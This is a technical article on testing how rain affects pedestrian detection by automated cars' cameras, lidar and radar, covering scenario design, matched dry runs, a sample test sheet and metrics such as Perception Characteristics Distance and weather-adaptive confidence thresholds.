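Dry asphalt scatters light in all directions. Water fills its small hollows, which makes the road darker from most angles and more like a mirror from shallow ones. A camera 1.3 metres above the ground views the road 40 metres ahead at an angle of less than 2 degrees. At that angle, a smooth sheet of water reflects about 80% of the light, compared with 2% from directly above. Real asphalt is rougher, so reflections are strongest in puddles and deep films.

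In the image, a pedestrian on such a road has an upside-down reflection below her feet. This can make the car underestimate her distance, because some single-camera systems estimate distance from where the feet meet the road. For the camera in the streak example, the feet of someone 40 metres away appear 49 pixels below the horizon. If the detector includes part of the reflection and puts the bottom of the bounding box 10 pixels too low, the estimate drops to 33 metres and the car may brake early.

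It is more dangerous for the box around a pedestrian to end too high than too low. Dark trousers can blend into dark, wet asphalt, so that the bottom of the box is 10 pixels too high. The car then places the pedestrian too far away, at 50 metres, and may brake too late. If someone is sitting or lying on the road, even less of their outline shows above the road surface.

Reflections can also create false objects. A detector may count a person and their clear reflection in a puddle as two people, or mistake a reflected lamp for another vehicle's light. Bright sky reflected in a wheel rut can look like a lane marking, while glare makes the real markings harder to see.

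There is little evidence on how much reflections from wet roads affect cameras. In *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance*, Li, Bamminger and colleagues (2023) tested how accurately a camera measured the side-to-side position of other cars. In daylight, its average error was 11 cm on a wet road without rain, compared with 2 cm on a dry road and 1 to 3 cm under sprinklers. They attribute the larger error to reflections and glare, but the road was also wet under the sprinklers, where the error was small. Falling drops may have roughened the water enough to break up reflections, or something else may have affected the measurements on the wet road without rain. The study did not test either explanation.

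### Dark skies and headlights

Thick storm clouds can cut daylight to a tenth or less of its level under ordinary cloud. A camera can amplify the signal to compensate, but this also amplifies the noise. Some noise is unavoidable because light arrives as individual photons. With a sixteenth of the light, this random noise is four times as large relative to the image. A loss of contrast that would be harmless in bright daylight can then hide a pedestrian in a dark coat.

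The camera can also lengthen its exposure, but this increases motion blur. If the exposure goes from 2 milliseconds to 32 while the car is turning at 20 degrees a second, the scene moves about 17 pixels during the exposure. An adult 20 metres away is roughly 38 pixels wide in the example camera's image, so the blur is nearly half the person's width. This blur most affects the image of people crossing the side street that the car is turning into.

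At night, the car's headlamps light up the rain. A drop 5 metres ahead receives about 64 times as much light per unit area as a pedestrian at 40 metres, so nearby streaks can be bright even though each crosses a pixel very briefly. In daylight the whole sky lights the drops, but *GTAV-NightRain* describes the light at night as coming from nearby, moving sources. Streaks are therefore bright inside the beams and almost invisible outside them. A wet road also reflects much of the headlamps' light forwards, away from the car, so the surface ahead looks darker to the car's camera and produces more glare for oncoming traffic.

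Oncoming headlamps degrade the image most when there is water on the glass. Each drop spreads their light into a patch of glare, where pixels may reach their maximum value and lose all detail. If the camera shortens its exposure to prevent this, the unlit parts of the scene get darker. In both cases, the camera is likely to miss a pedestrian standing beside the oncoming car or crossing behind it. The bright patches may also look like the lamps of vehicles that aren't there.

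### How radar and lidar differ

Radar and lidar supply their own signal, so they work in the dark, but the signal has to pass through the rain twice. By the calculation above, lidar in rain of 50 mm/h keeps about 65% of its signal from an object 50 metres away, and falling drops can send back false echoes. Pao and colleagues found that drops on the lidar's cover can also cause errors in distance. Ouster's *Lidar vs. camera* claims that the wide opening of its lidar lets light pass around such drops, whereas a single bead can obscure much of a camera's view. Ouster sells lidar, but the geometry supports the general point. Radar waves are millimetres long, so raindrops affect them much less than they affect light, but heavy rain still weakens the signal and adds echoes. A film of water on the radar's cover weakens the signal further. Li and colleagues cite a simulation in which rain of 150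 mm/h cut radar's range to 45% of normal. In their own tests, radar's average sideways error was about half a metre in every condition, wet or dry, which is enough to confuse a pedestrian on the kerb with one in the road.

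## Choosing the scenarios and images

Before testing a car in rain, an engineer has to write a list of cases that another laboratory could repeat. Each case specifies the weather, the state of the car, what is on the road and what the car should do. A tester who uses stored images needs the same list to decide which images to collect and how to label them.

### The variables

ISO 34502 and 34503 give engineers a common way to describe test conditions but leave the values to them. For a town road, a tester might start with these:

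| Variable | Example values | Record as well |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall intensity | 0, 30, 50, 80 mm/h | drop size distribution |
| Wind | calm, headwind, crosswind | strongest gust |
| Light | day, dark storm cloud, night | street lamps, oncoming headlamps |
| Glass and wipers | clear, beaded with drops, smeared by a worn blade | wiper speed |
| Road surface | dry, wet, puddles | water depth, grip |
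| Car's speed | 20, 30, 40, 50 km/h | any slowing before the target appears |
| Target | adult, child, cyclist, branch | size, clothing, anything carried |
| Position and movement | standing, crossing, stepping out from behind a vehicle | speed, starting distance |

The three wet rainfall levels in the table are those Xia and colleagues report for Jtown, a Japanese test site. A developer whose system has a rainfall limit of 40 mm/h would do better to choose two levels close to it.

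The condition of the glass needs its own row because it can change while the rain stays the same. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reports a test of pedestrian detection under dense December cloud, which required a correct detection in three consecutive images. The detection rate was 100% without rain, 8.3% in rain, and 41.6% in rain when jets of air kept water off the lens. A tester who wrote down only "rain" would have recorded the last two results under the same condition. This was a single experiment, so the percentages won't carry over to other cars.

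The motoring association AAA used another method to separate the effect of a wet windscreen from that of rain in the air. It sprayed the windscreen in front of the camera with a high-pressure water jet on the car's roof, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. This wets the glass without filling the air ahead with rain.

Dirt and wear also affect what reaches the camera. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) tested lasting faults, such as road grime and poor repairs, at three levels of severity. Driver-assistance functions shut down, worked less well or were unaffected, depending on the car's software and other sensors.

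Rain affects a car in so many ways that testers also need a way to decide which effects to leave out. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) has tables that list disturbances, such as heavy rain, kicked-up rain and puddles, in rows and the physical mechanisms behind them in columns. If two disturbances work through the same mechanism, the tester may use whichever is easier to reproduce, as long as it is at least as severe as anything expected within the operational design domain. A cloud of fine spray could then stand in for distant heavy rain, because both lower contrast, but not for drops on the glass, which bend light. The framework's worked camera scenarios cover occlusion, lost contrast and overexposure, and its occlusion model treats refraction by rainwater as minor, so testers should add drops on the glass.

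### Pedestrians and cyclists

Rain changes what people look like and how they move. An umbrella hides the head and shoulders, which are distinctive parts of a person's outline, and someone who tilts it into the wind may not see the car coming.

Umbrellas also complicate the scoring. Suppose a woman 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide carries an umbrella one metre across, with its top two metres above the ground. A box around the woman alone covers 0.85 square metres and a box that includes the umbrella covers 2, so their IoU is only 0.43. If the labeller leaves the umbrella out and the detector includes it, the tester counts a good detection as a miss. Labellers need to apply one rule for umbrellas to wet and dry images alike.

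Hoods and ponchos hide the neck, arms and waist. A cape can make a cyclist and the handlebars look like one shape, or cover a wheelchair user and most of the chair. Cloth also darkens as it soaks, so a dummy in a dry navy coat is easier to see than a person who has been out in the rain for ten minutes in the same coat. People bend forward into the rain and run for shelter. An adult walking at 5 km/h takes 1.4 seconds to cover the last two metres to the car's path, but one running at 12 km/h takes 0.6 seconds.

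Testers can vary a dummy's appearance only to a limited extent on a track. Perez and colleagues did not vary appearance in their tests because manufacturers train sensors on real people, and nobody can guarantee that a sensor will still classify an altered dummy as a person. If a car misses a dummy with an umbrella in the rain, the tester first has to check that the car recognises the same dummy and umbrella in dry weather. Photographs of real people with umbrellas avoid this problem, but they can't show whether the car would have braked.

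Children need their own test cases. In the example camera from the previous section, a child 1.15 metres tall at 40 metres is 43 pixels high, the same as an adult at 59 metres. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight pedestrian detectors and found that all of them missed children significantly more often than adults in images without rain. In rain, the miss rate rose for every group of people, but three of the four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians no longer showed a significant gap between children and adults. The study calls this improvement in fairness marginal, and it doesn't mean that children were detected more reliably, since a gap can close because the detectors miss more adults.

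*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) lists bad weather and hidden objects as causes of perception errors and late detection. A test can combine the two by having a pedestrian dummy step out from behind a lorry, in its spray. The tester can vary the delay, for example by starting the dummy one or three seconds after the lorry has passed. The lorry should also make some passes with no dummy, to check that the car doesn't brake for the spray alone.

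### Storm obstacles

A storm can leave objects on the road that the detector has no class for. A detector that has only the classes "pedestrian", "car" and "bicycle" will not label a fallen branch, so the car needs another way to detect that the lane is blocked. A branch 30 cm thick is about 11 pixels high at 40 metres in the example camera's image. The tester should include a branch that would damage the car, which the car should stop for or steer around. The tester should also include scattered leaves and twigs, which are harmless and which the car should drive over.

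Blown debris adds movement to the scenarios. A sheet of plywood sliding across a 3.5-metre lane at 5 metres per second blocks the car for less than a second, and from a distance it looks much like cardboard. Slowing down is a reasonable response to both, but an emergency stop for cardboard on a wet motorway could cause a crash. Airborne leaves act more like rain, and *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* (Murschitz, 2018) groups them with fog, rain and snow as particles.

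Downed cables are the hardest to see. A cable 2 cm thick covers less than one pixel at 40 metres, so the system may have to rely on nearby clues, such as leaning poles, cones or warning tape. ABC7 News reported that after a storm in San Francisco, two driverless cars from Cruise, then a robotaxi operator, drove through yellow caution tape and onto downed power lines. The Drive reports that the cars either ignored the tape or failed to detect it. These faults need different remedies, so the tester should log both whether the system detected the tape and whether the car stopped. Tape 7.5 cm wide is about 3 pixels high at 40 metres and may twist in the wind, so a good test includes both taut and flapping tape.

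The depth of standing water is hard to judge from a camera image, because a flooded underpass and a film of water on flat asphalt can both appear as a smooth reflection of the sky. Driverless cars have entered floodwater in service, so the list of scenarios needs a deep pool, or a safe imitation of one behind a barrier, and a shallow pool that looks similar. If nothing else indicates the depth, such as a submerged kerb or a map of low ground, the car should stop before the water or take another route. The shallow pool checks that the car doesn't avoid every puddle, which would make it useless in the rain.

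Storms can also cut the power to traffic lights. When a substation fire blacked out part of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road or pulled over, although the company said it had designed them to treat dead signals as four-way stops. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and that Waymo blamed the scale of the outage. A test with one dark signal and no traffic might have missed this problem, so testers should include several dark junctions in a row, with other drivers waiting. In rain, they should also check that the car can tell a dead signal from a working one hidden by a raindrop on the glass.

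### Scenes without a person

A system could pass every pedestrian case by braking for anything upright, so the tester also needs scenes that contain something like a person but no person. Examples are a life-size poster in a bus shelter, a reflection in a puddle, an empty coat on a railing, a loose umbrella and a plastic bag blowing across the road. The *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, a list of conditions that can mislead image software, includes mirrors that make an algorithm count too many light sources, and a wet road can have the same effect at night. The car should not brake hard in any of these scenes, though it may reasonably slow for the bag until it has passed.

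A few track runs can't show that false braking is rare enough. Suppose a car passes 500 harmless objects in an hour of city driving and brakes wrongly for one in 10,000. It will brake needlessly about once every 20 hours, yet almost certainly pass 20 test runs. Long recordings from wet streets are better. The tester plays them through the software and counts how often it would have braked.

Some images should make the system report that it cannot see. *WildDash*, a set of difficult driving images by Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, includes 15 pictures outside the software's task, such as an upside-down street and an aquarium, to check whether the software lowers its confidence. For a rain test, the equivalent is a picture taken through glass covered in water. An empty list of pedestrians would be the wrong output for such a picture, because the car might then treat the road as clear.

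### Sudden changes and expected responses

Conditions can also change during a run. A car may leave a tunnel at 80 km/h with dry glass and its wipers off, and drive into rain. If the wipers take two seconds to start, the car covers 44 metres while drops collect on the glass and the camera adjusts to daylight. A stopped car just beyond the exit would test whether the system can cope with the rain and the change in light together. To simulate a sudden downpour, the tester should turn on the water once the car is tracking a pedestrian, and check whether it loses track of them.

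The right response depends on more than whether someone is in the road, so the tester has to write it down before the run. If a pedestrian is in the car's path and there is room to stop, the car should detect her and brake. If rain has shortened the detection distance, the car should slow down before anyone appears. Suppose the car can detect a pedestrian from 15 metres, needs half a second to confirm her, and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At 36 km/h, it travels 5 metres before braking and 10 metres while braking, so it stops just in time, but at any higher speed it would hit her.

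A detection distance that is long enough at one speed can be too short at another. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) suggests that testers might relax their requirements for a system's field of view when the car drives slowly because of rain. That is fair only if the car does slow down, so testers should measure its speed.

If the rain exceeds the limit of the operational design domain, an automated car should stop in a safe place. A driver-assistance system should warn the driver and keep whatever braking ability it has.

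Some collisions are unavoidable. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road, the car will hit her at about 31 km/h even if it brakes at once. Every car would fail a test that allowed no contact in this case. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association sorts events by whether they are foreseeable and preventable, and expects only reduced harm where a collision is foreseeable but unpreventable. It leaves each manufacturer to decide on precautions against risks that haven't yet become hazards, and does not test those precautions uniformly. Slowing down in heavy rain on an empty street is arguably such a precaution. If so, the Association's framework omits one of the most useful things a car can do in a storm, and a rain test should include it.

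### From 864 cases to a list that testers can run

Suppose the tester keeps four rain levels, three light levels, three glass states and four speeds from the table. The six targets are an adult, an adult with an umbrella, a child, a cyclist, a wheelchair user and a fallen branch. The number of cases is:

4 × 3 × 3 × 6 × 4 = 864

Running every case once, at ten minutes each, takes 144 hours, or 18 eight-hour days. Adding three road surfaces and three kinds of movement would raise the total to 7,776 cases.

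Pairwise testing shortens the list by requiring only that every pair of values appear together in at least one case. The original five variables have 157 such pairs, including "night with umbrella" and "smeared glass at 50 km/h", and each case covers ten. The list needs at least 24 cases because each of the six targets must be paired with each of the four speeds. Adding the road surfaces and movements would not raise this minimum, although the actual list might grow a little. *ComOpT* (2021) used the same method to choose driving scenes by weather, road shape and the car's manoeuvre.

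Such a list can miss a failure that occurs only when three factors combine. For example, a detector might miss a person with an umbrella only at night and through smeared glass. There are 54 combinations of light, glass and target, and 24 cases can cover at most 24 of them, so the list leaves out more than half. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 96 cases, because six targets, four rain levels and four speeds alone make 96 combinations.

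The case for short lists comes from ordinary software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the American standards institute NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures and that nearly all failures involve no more than six. It therefore recommends testing combinations of more than two factors. The same pattern is less certain to hold for trained detectors, because they respond to thousands of pixels rather than a few settings.

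*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) gives an example of how oddly factors can interact. A detector found both a car and a pedestrian when the car and the pedestrian's trousers were blue. When the car and trousers were white, it missed the car. With a different type of car, still in white, it found the car but missed the pedestrian, which testers could not have predicted from trouser colour alone.

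The combination of values also has to be physically possible. An ordinary windscreen does not stay completely dry in rain at 80 mm/h, so "clear" in the table means that good wipers are keeping up with the rain. Beaded glass with no rain is possible, since a passing lorry can wet the windscreen after a shower.

### Where further cases come from

Combinations only cover variables that the tester has thought of. ISO 21448 starts from known weaknesses instead. Engineers identify what the system may do badly, look for conditions that would expose it, and turn each condition into a concrete test, as *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes. For example, if a tracker is known to lose people after missing them in several images, the tester adds a case in which a slow wiper lets drops build up just as someone starts to cross.

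The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* helps find unnoticed weaknesses. It applies guide words such as "more", "less", "before" and "faster" to the properties of a part of the scene, such as a light source. A tester can do the same with rain. "Before" suggests rain that reaches the glass before the wipers start, and "faster" suggests light that changes faster than the camera can adjust its exposure.

*CV-HAZOP*, the paper that introduced the checklist, also uses it to revise image sets. Testers add images of missing hazards and drop images that show only hazards already covered. Zendel and colleagues applied the checklist to about 1,800 images from dashboard-camera videos. They rated ten groups of hazards in each image as absent, low or high, and chose "high" when a hazard affected much of the image or the appearance of people or vehicles. Testers can then compare a detector's scores at each level of severity.

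Those groups are too broad for rain. One covers mist, fog, rain and snow, and another covers raindrops on the windscreen, smudges and reflections of the car's interior. A rain set needs separate labels for falling rain, drops on the glass, spray and road reflections, along with the measured rainfall where it is known. Its description should give the number of different people as well as the number of pictures, because ten seconds of video at 30 images a second gives 300 pictures of the same person.

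Crash records help show whether the list covers what happens on real roads. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association compares its traffic scenarios with German, American and Japanese crash data, and its 2026 edition extends the comparison to pedestrians and cyclists. These records show who was moving where before a crash, but they mostly describe human drivers' mistakes. They contain little about errors such as a camera mistaking a reflection for a person.

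Testers can also choose values according to how often they occur. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a method that builds a list of combinations, draws exact values from real-world probabilities, and then groups the results to pick representative hazardous cases. For rain, this would give plenty of drizzle and hardly any cloudbursts, so a tester interested in storms has to reserve some places on the list for them.

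A search looks directly for scenarios in which the system fails. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) distinguishes methods that choose cases without using earlier results from guided searches, which use each result to choose the next case. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) combines the two approaches. It uses a combination list to set the factors that have a few distinct values, then searches for values of the continuous factors that make the system fail.

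Suppose the list includes a pedestrian with an umbrella at night, seen through smeared glass. In a simulator, the car stops 6 metres short of her at 30 km/h and 2 metres short at 40 km/h. A search for failures then tries higher speeds and varies the rainfall or the moment she steps out, until the car hits her. This can find failures that nobody would have put on a list, but it doesn't show how common they are. If the simulator simulates rain poorly, the failure may not happen on a real road, so testers should try to reproduce it there before redesigning anything.

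### Matching dry cases

When a car fails to detect a pedestrian in the rain, the rain may not be the cause. Testers can check by repeating the run without water but with the same dummy, clothing, light and speeds. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) illustrates this kind of comparison for a car that uses radar to follow other vehicles, showing a scene with the triggering condition next to one without it.

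In tests at Virginia Tech for *Perception Characteristics Distance*, researchers left the dummy's rain poncho on during dry runs so that its clothing would match the rainy runs. The image set is less well matched in other ways. The pedestrian was on average 108 metres away in the clear daylight images and 153 metres away in the rainy daylight ones, so comparing scores directly would confuse the effect of rain with that of distance. The set also has no clear images at night, so it can't separate the effects of rain and darkness.

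Four cases are enough to separate the effects of rain and darkness. Suppose a car detects a pedestrian from 60 metres on a dry day, 45 on a wet day, 40 on a dry night and 18 on a wet night. Rain alone shortens the detection distance by 15 metres, and darkness alone shortens it by 20. If these losses added up, the car would detect the pedestrian from 25 metres on a wet night. The additional loss of 7 metres comes from rain and darkness acting together, perhaps because of glare on the wet glass.

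### A complete test case

The sheet below describes one case for an automated car with a stated rainfall limit of 40 mm/h. The dummy starts 4 metres from the centre of the car's path and walks at 5 km/h, so it reaches the centre in 2.9 seconds. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 32 metres in that time. The car needs 12.3 metres to stop on the wet road, so it must start braking within 1.8 seconds of the dummy's first step.

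| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure how rain affects detection of a pedestrian with an umbrella at night |
| Rain | 30 mm/h, measured along the car's path; discard the run below 25 or above 35 |
| Wind | Below 3 metres per second |
| Light | No street lamps or oncoming traffic; low beams on |
| Glass and wipers | Clean glass, new blades, automatic wipers |
| Road | Straight, level asphalt, wet but without puddles; grip allows braking at 5 metres per second squared |
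| Car | Approaches at 40 km/h from 150 metres away; may slow down by itself |
| Target | Adult dummy in a wetted dark coat and trousers, with a black umbrella one metre across held low over its head; non-metal frame to limit changes to the radar signal |
| Position and movement | Waits on the right, 4 metres from the centre of the car's path, then crosses at 5 km/h |
| Start of movement | When the car is 2.9 seconds from the crossing point at its current speed |
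| Expected response | Detect the dummy while it waits, brake in time and stop without touching it; no request to end the trip, because the rain is within the limit |
| Record | Distance at first detection and at first confirmed track, confidence scores, start of braking, stopping point or impact speed, warnings |
| Box for scoring | Includes the person, excludes the umbrella |
| Matching dry case | Same night, dummy, umbrella and wetted clothes, but dry road and no water; compare detection distances, because the better grip also shortens the stop |
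| Further comparisons | Rain without the umbrella; wet road without falling rain; umbrella alone, with no dummy |

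## How a rain test is judged

The test sheet records what the car did, but someone still has to decide whether that was good enough. If a pedestrian is in the car's path, the car has to detect her before the last point at which it can stop. The distance from that point to her is:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 50 km/h with a delay of half a second, d is about 18 metres on a dry road where the car can brake at 9 metres per second squared, and about 26 metres on a wet road where it can brake at only 5.

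| Car's speed (km/h) | Distance needed at 9 m/s² (dry) | Distance needed at 5 m/s² (wet) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 m | 11 m |
| 40 | 12 m | 18 m |
| 50 | 18 m | 26 m |
| 60 | 24 m | 36 m |
| 80 | 39 m | 60 m |

On a wet road, a car therefore needs to detect a pedestrian earlier, but rain may delay detection. Even a small shortfall in distance matters because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. If the car detects the pedestrian s metres too late but still has time to brake, it hits her at √(2as), where a is its deceleration. On the wet road, that is 11 km/h for a shortfall of one metre and 20 km/h for three metres. A test that reports only whether the car detected the pedestrian omits the most important measurement, the distance at which it did so.

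### What average precision leaves out

Average precision (AP) does not account for distance. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian from 100 metres away and records one image per metre. One detector misses her in the 20 farthest images and finds her in the rest. A second detector finds her from the start but loses her between 40 and 20 metres, because a drop of water slides across the glass. Both find her in 80% of the images, and if their boxes and scores are otherwise alike, they have the same AP. But the second detector loses her just when a car at 50 km/h has to start braking. The car can still stop in time only if its tracker keeps predicting her position for almost a second and a half without a new detection.

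AP also does not depend on the order of the images, so 20 misses in a row count the same as 20 isolated ones. A tracker bridges isolated misses, which engineers call flicker, much more easily than a long gap.

AP also does not reflect the confidence threshold in use, because it depends on how the detector ranks its boxes, not on the values of their scores. If rain halved every score in a set of images, AP would stay the same, although the scores for many pedestrians might fall below the car's threshold.

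### Perception Characteristics Distance

Researchers at Virginia Tech proposed a measure that brings distance and flicker back in. *Perception Characteristics Distance* gives both the paper and the measure their name, which the researchers shorten to PCD. To calculate it, a tester needs a series of images of one object with the true distance for each, and then takes these steps:

1. Multiply the IoU of the detector's box by its confidence score. A box with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.7 gets 0.56.
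2. Plot these products against distance and fit a smooth curve, which gives the mean score at each distance.
3. Find the distances at which the scatter around the curve changes markedly, split the range there, and calculate the standard deviation within each part.
4. Assume that the scores at each distance follow a normal distribution, and calculate the probability that a score exceeds a chosen minimum.
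5. Take the farthest distance at which this probability is above a second chosen minimum.

In symbols, with Y for the score at distance x:

PCD = max { x : P(Y > y_min) > p_min }

For example, a tester might require a score above 0.5 with a probability above 90%. If the mean score at 30 metres is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the probability is 98%, so 30 metres qualifies. If the mean at 45 metres is 0.60 with the same standard deviation, the probability is 84%, so 45 metres doesn't qualify. If flicker then doubles the standard deviation at 30 metres to 0.20, the probability there also drops to 84%, and the PCD becomes shorter than 30 metres even though the mean score hasn't changed.

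The measure penalises flicker only if the minimum probability is above 50%. At exactly 50%, scatter has no effect, and the PCD is the distance at which the mean score falls to the minimum. Below 50%, more scatter makes the PCD longer, because an erratic detector exceeds the minimum score more often by chance. For pedestrian emergency braking, the researchers suggest values of about 0.1 to 0.3 for both the minimum score and the minimum probability, because they consider early detection more important than precision there. This reasoning supports a low minimum score, but such a low minimum probability would accept a detector that scores below the minimum in most images. For pedestrians, a tester should combine a low minimum score with a high minimum probability.

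The formula also takes the farthest distance that qualifies, even if a nearer one does not. This makes no difference when scores decline steadily with distance, but if a drop on the glass hides the pedestrian between 40 and 20 metres, the formula could still return a PCD of 80 metres. A rain test should require every shorter distance to qualify too.

The normal distribution only roughly fits a detector that either finds the person or misses her. If the detector scores 0.7 in 80% of images and 0 in the rest, it exceeds 0.5 in 80% of images, but the normal calculation gives 58%. Counting the images that score above 0.5 would avoid this error if there were enough images at each distance.

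Finally, the measure does not count false alarms. The researchers set no confidence threshold and kept only the highest-scoring "car" or "person" box in each image. A detector that also drew ten boxes around reflections would get the same PCD if those boxes scored lower than the correct one.

### The average PCD

The PCD depends on the two minimums, so the researchers also average it over a range of values for both to get the average PCD (aPCD). Like AP, the aPCD lets them rank detectors without first choosing a threshold. In 11 of their 16 experiments, the detectors with a high aPCD also did well on AP and similar measures. In others, the rankings differed. With a pedestrian dummy in clear daylight, for example, a detector called GLIP had a lower AP50 than one called Deformable DETR (0.27 against 0.37) but a higher aPCD (27 metres against 25 metres).

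Subtracting a car's stopping distance from the aPCD does not give a safety margin, because the aPCD is an average across detector settings and the car uses only one. For example, a detector might have a PCD of 45 metres at the most lenient settings and 15 metres at the strictest, with an aPCD of 30 metres. This is more than the 26 metres a car needs to stop from 50 km/h on a wet road. But if the PCD at the car's setting is 20 metres, the car hits the pedestrian at 28 km/h.

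The aPCD can also make a detector look worse than it is in use, because the average includes strict settings that few distant boxes can meet. For the pedestrian dummy in clear daylight, the aPCD of the five object detectors ranged from 14 to 27 metres, and four of the five had a lower aPCD in daylight rain. An engineer cannot tell from these values whether a particular car would have stopped, but they are useful for comparing detectors on the same images, or one detector in matched wet and dry runs. To judge whether a car would stop, the tester should use the PCD at the car's own settings, or directly measure the distance at which the car confirms the pedestrian.

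### From rainfall to a sensor's maximum range

All these measures describe only the rain in which the tester collected the images. Predicting a sensor's range in other rain requires knowing how much of its signal that rain removes. *Proof of Concept Study* (Jones, Dudley and colleagues, 2020) works through this calculation for lidar and radar on behalf of Britain's Met Office and National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute.

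They assumed that a sensor needs a certain minimum echo to detect a target. In dry air the echo falls to this minimum at a distance L₀, the dry range. In rain it falls to the same minimum at a shorter distance L. For lidar, the two are related by:

exp(−2γL)/L² = 1/L₀²

Here γ is the extinction coefficient of the rain at the sensor's wavelength. The factor of 2 appears because the light crosses the rain twice, and L² appears because light reflected from the target spreads out on its way back. A radar beam spreads in both directions, so the radar equation has a fourth power instead of a square.

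| Sensor | Dry range | Range at 100 mm/h, standard drop sizes | Range at 100 mm/h, shower drop sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 110 m | 70 m | 66–78 m |
| Radar | 250 m | 140 m | 128–158 m |

The standard drop sizes are those of the Marshall-Palmer distribution. The ranges for showers show why it is better to report a range with an interval around it than a single number for each rainfall intensity. The ranges were calculated for invented but realistic sensors, not measured in tests, and the calculations leave out spray. In a separate simulation, Jones and colleagues also found that a 0.4 mm film of water on a radar's cover distorted the beam and reflected part of it back.

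The results don't apply to cameras, because a camera's range depends on the pedestrian's contrast and size in the image and on how well the detector can use them. Jones and colleagues also left object recognition out of the proof of concept because they considered it too complex for the project. A lidar can receive a strong echo from a person without its software recognising the person.

The way they divided the problem is still useful for cameras. A tester can measure how much contrast the rain removes, and separately how much contrast the detector can lose before it misses people. If the car misses someone whose image had enough contrast, the software is probably at fault. Jones and colleagues propose many cheap tests of single sensors, fewer tests of whole cars under artificial rain, and a small number in natural weather. All the tests would use the same reference targets and measurements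 so that the results can be combined.

The two institutes later measured sensors outdoors for about two years at Cardington, in England. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory's *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024) describes a day in October 2022 when torrential rain gave way to moderate rain and then fog. A lidar was aimed at three identical targets 16, 53 and 69 metres away. In practically the same weather, the echo from one target could get stronger while another got weaker and the third did not change. The institutes suggest that condensation on the sensor and targets contributed, along with small differences in viewing angle. These results are a reason not to rely on the neat curves that the range equations produce.

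Uncertainty also affects how a developer sets the rainfall limit in a car's operational design domain (ODD). According to the Met Office and National Physical Laboratory, people pay much less attention to the accuracy of the limit than to how accurately the car can measure rain. Say tests put the limit at 40 mm/h with a standard error of 10, and the car measures rain with a standard error of 5. If both errors are independent and normally distributed, the car can be 95% confident that it is within the true limit only while it measures less than about 22 mm/h. A perfect rain sensor would raise that threshold to only 24 mm/h, whereas a perfectly known limit would raise it to 32 mm/h. In this case the developer should spend money on more tests rather than on a better rain sensor.

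### Misses, false alarms, delay and impact speed

For the detector, the basic measure is recall at the confidence threshold the car uses. It should cover only people the car needs to detect. If half the people in the images are 150 metres away, missing them lowers recall without making a car in town any more dangerous. A tester assessing a car at 50 km/h could count only people 20 to 40 metres away and report results for children and adults separately.

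Recall means little without the number of false alarms at the same threshold. Researchers usually count false alarms per image, but a passenger would care about how many times an hour the car brakes needlessly. At 30 images a second, one false alarm per thousand images adds up to 108 an hour. The tracker will discard most of those that last for only one image, so the tester also has to count how many remain after tracking and how many make the car brake.

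Delay to first detection is the time from when the pedestrian becomes visible to when the software detects her. AP does not measure this delay. *Perception Characteristics Distance* mentions a separate measure, Average Delay, which other researchers proposed for measuring it at a limited rate of false alarms. Testers need to state whether they measure the delay to the first detection or to the first confirmed track. In the stopping example, an extra half second of delay at 50 km/h means the car travels another 7 metres before braking, so it hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h instead of stopping just short of her.

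The number of collisions avoided and the impact speed depend on the whole system, including the brakes, so they are the best measures of what happens to the pedestrian but poor measures of the camera. A car with weak vision and good tyres may avoid a pedestrian whom a car with good vision and worn tyres would hit. Testers should therefore log the detection distance in every run, even if the car stops.

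Impact speed is more informative than a count of collisions because it distinguishes a touch at 3 km/h from a crash at 40 km/h. But averaging it can hide a severe crash. A car that stops in nine runs out of ten and hits the dummy at 40 km/h in the tenth has an average impact speed of 4 km/h. Another car that hits the dummy at 4 km/h in every run has the same average but is much less likely to kill anyone. The American standard would fail both cars for touching the dummy, while Euro NCAP gives partial marks for slow impacts.

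### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

If rain lowers the detector's scores, a developer could lower the confidence threshold whenever it rains. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, studied how to choose such thresholds so that the share of missed objects stays within a set budget. They left the detector, a large YOLOv8 model, unchanged. Their baseline method, called conformal risk control, uses labelled images from one kind of weather and picks the highest threshold that satisfies:

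(n/(n + 1)) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of images, R is the average share of objects missed per image at that threshold, and α is the budget. The extra term adds a safety margin because there are only n images. With a budget of 20% and 93 images, the detector may miss at most 19.1% of the objects per image on average. The margin also sets a minimum number of images. A budget of 1% requires at least 99 images, and with exactly 99 the detector must find every object.

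In return, the method guarantees that the expected share of missed objects in a new image is no more than α. The guarantee holds only if the new image is exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means it could just as well have been one of them. Images from a new storm with different drops, roads and lighting may not meet this condition, and Taylor and colleagues point out that weather lasting several minutes breaks it.

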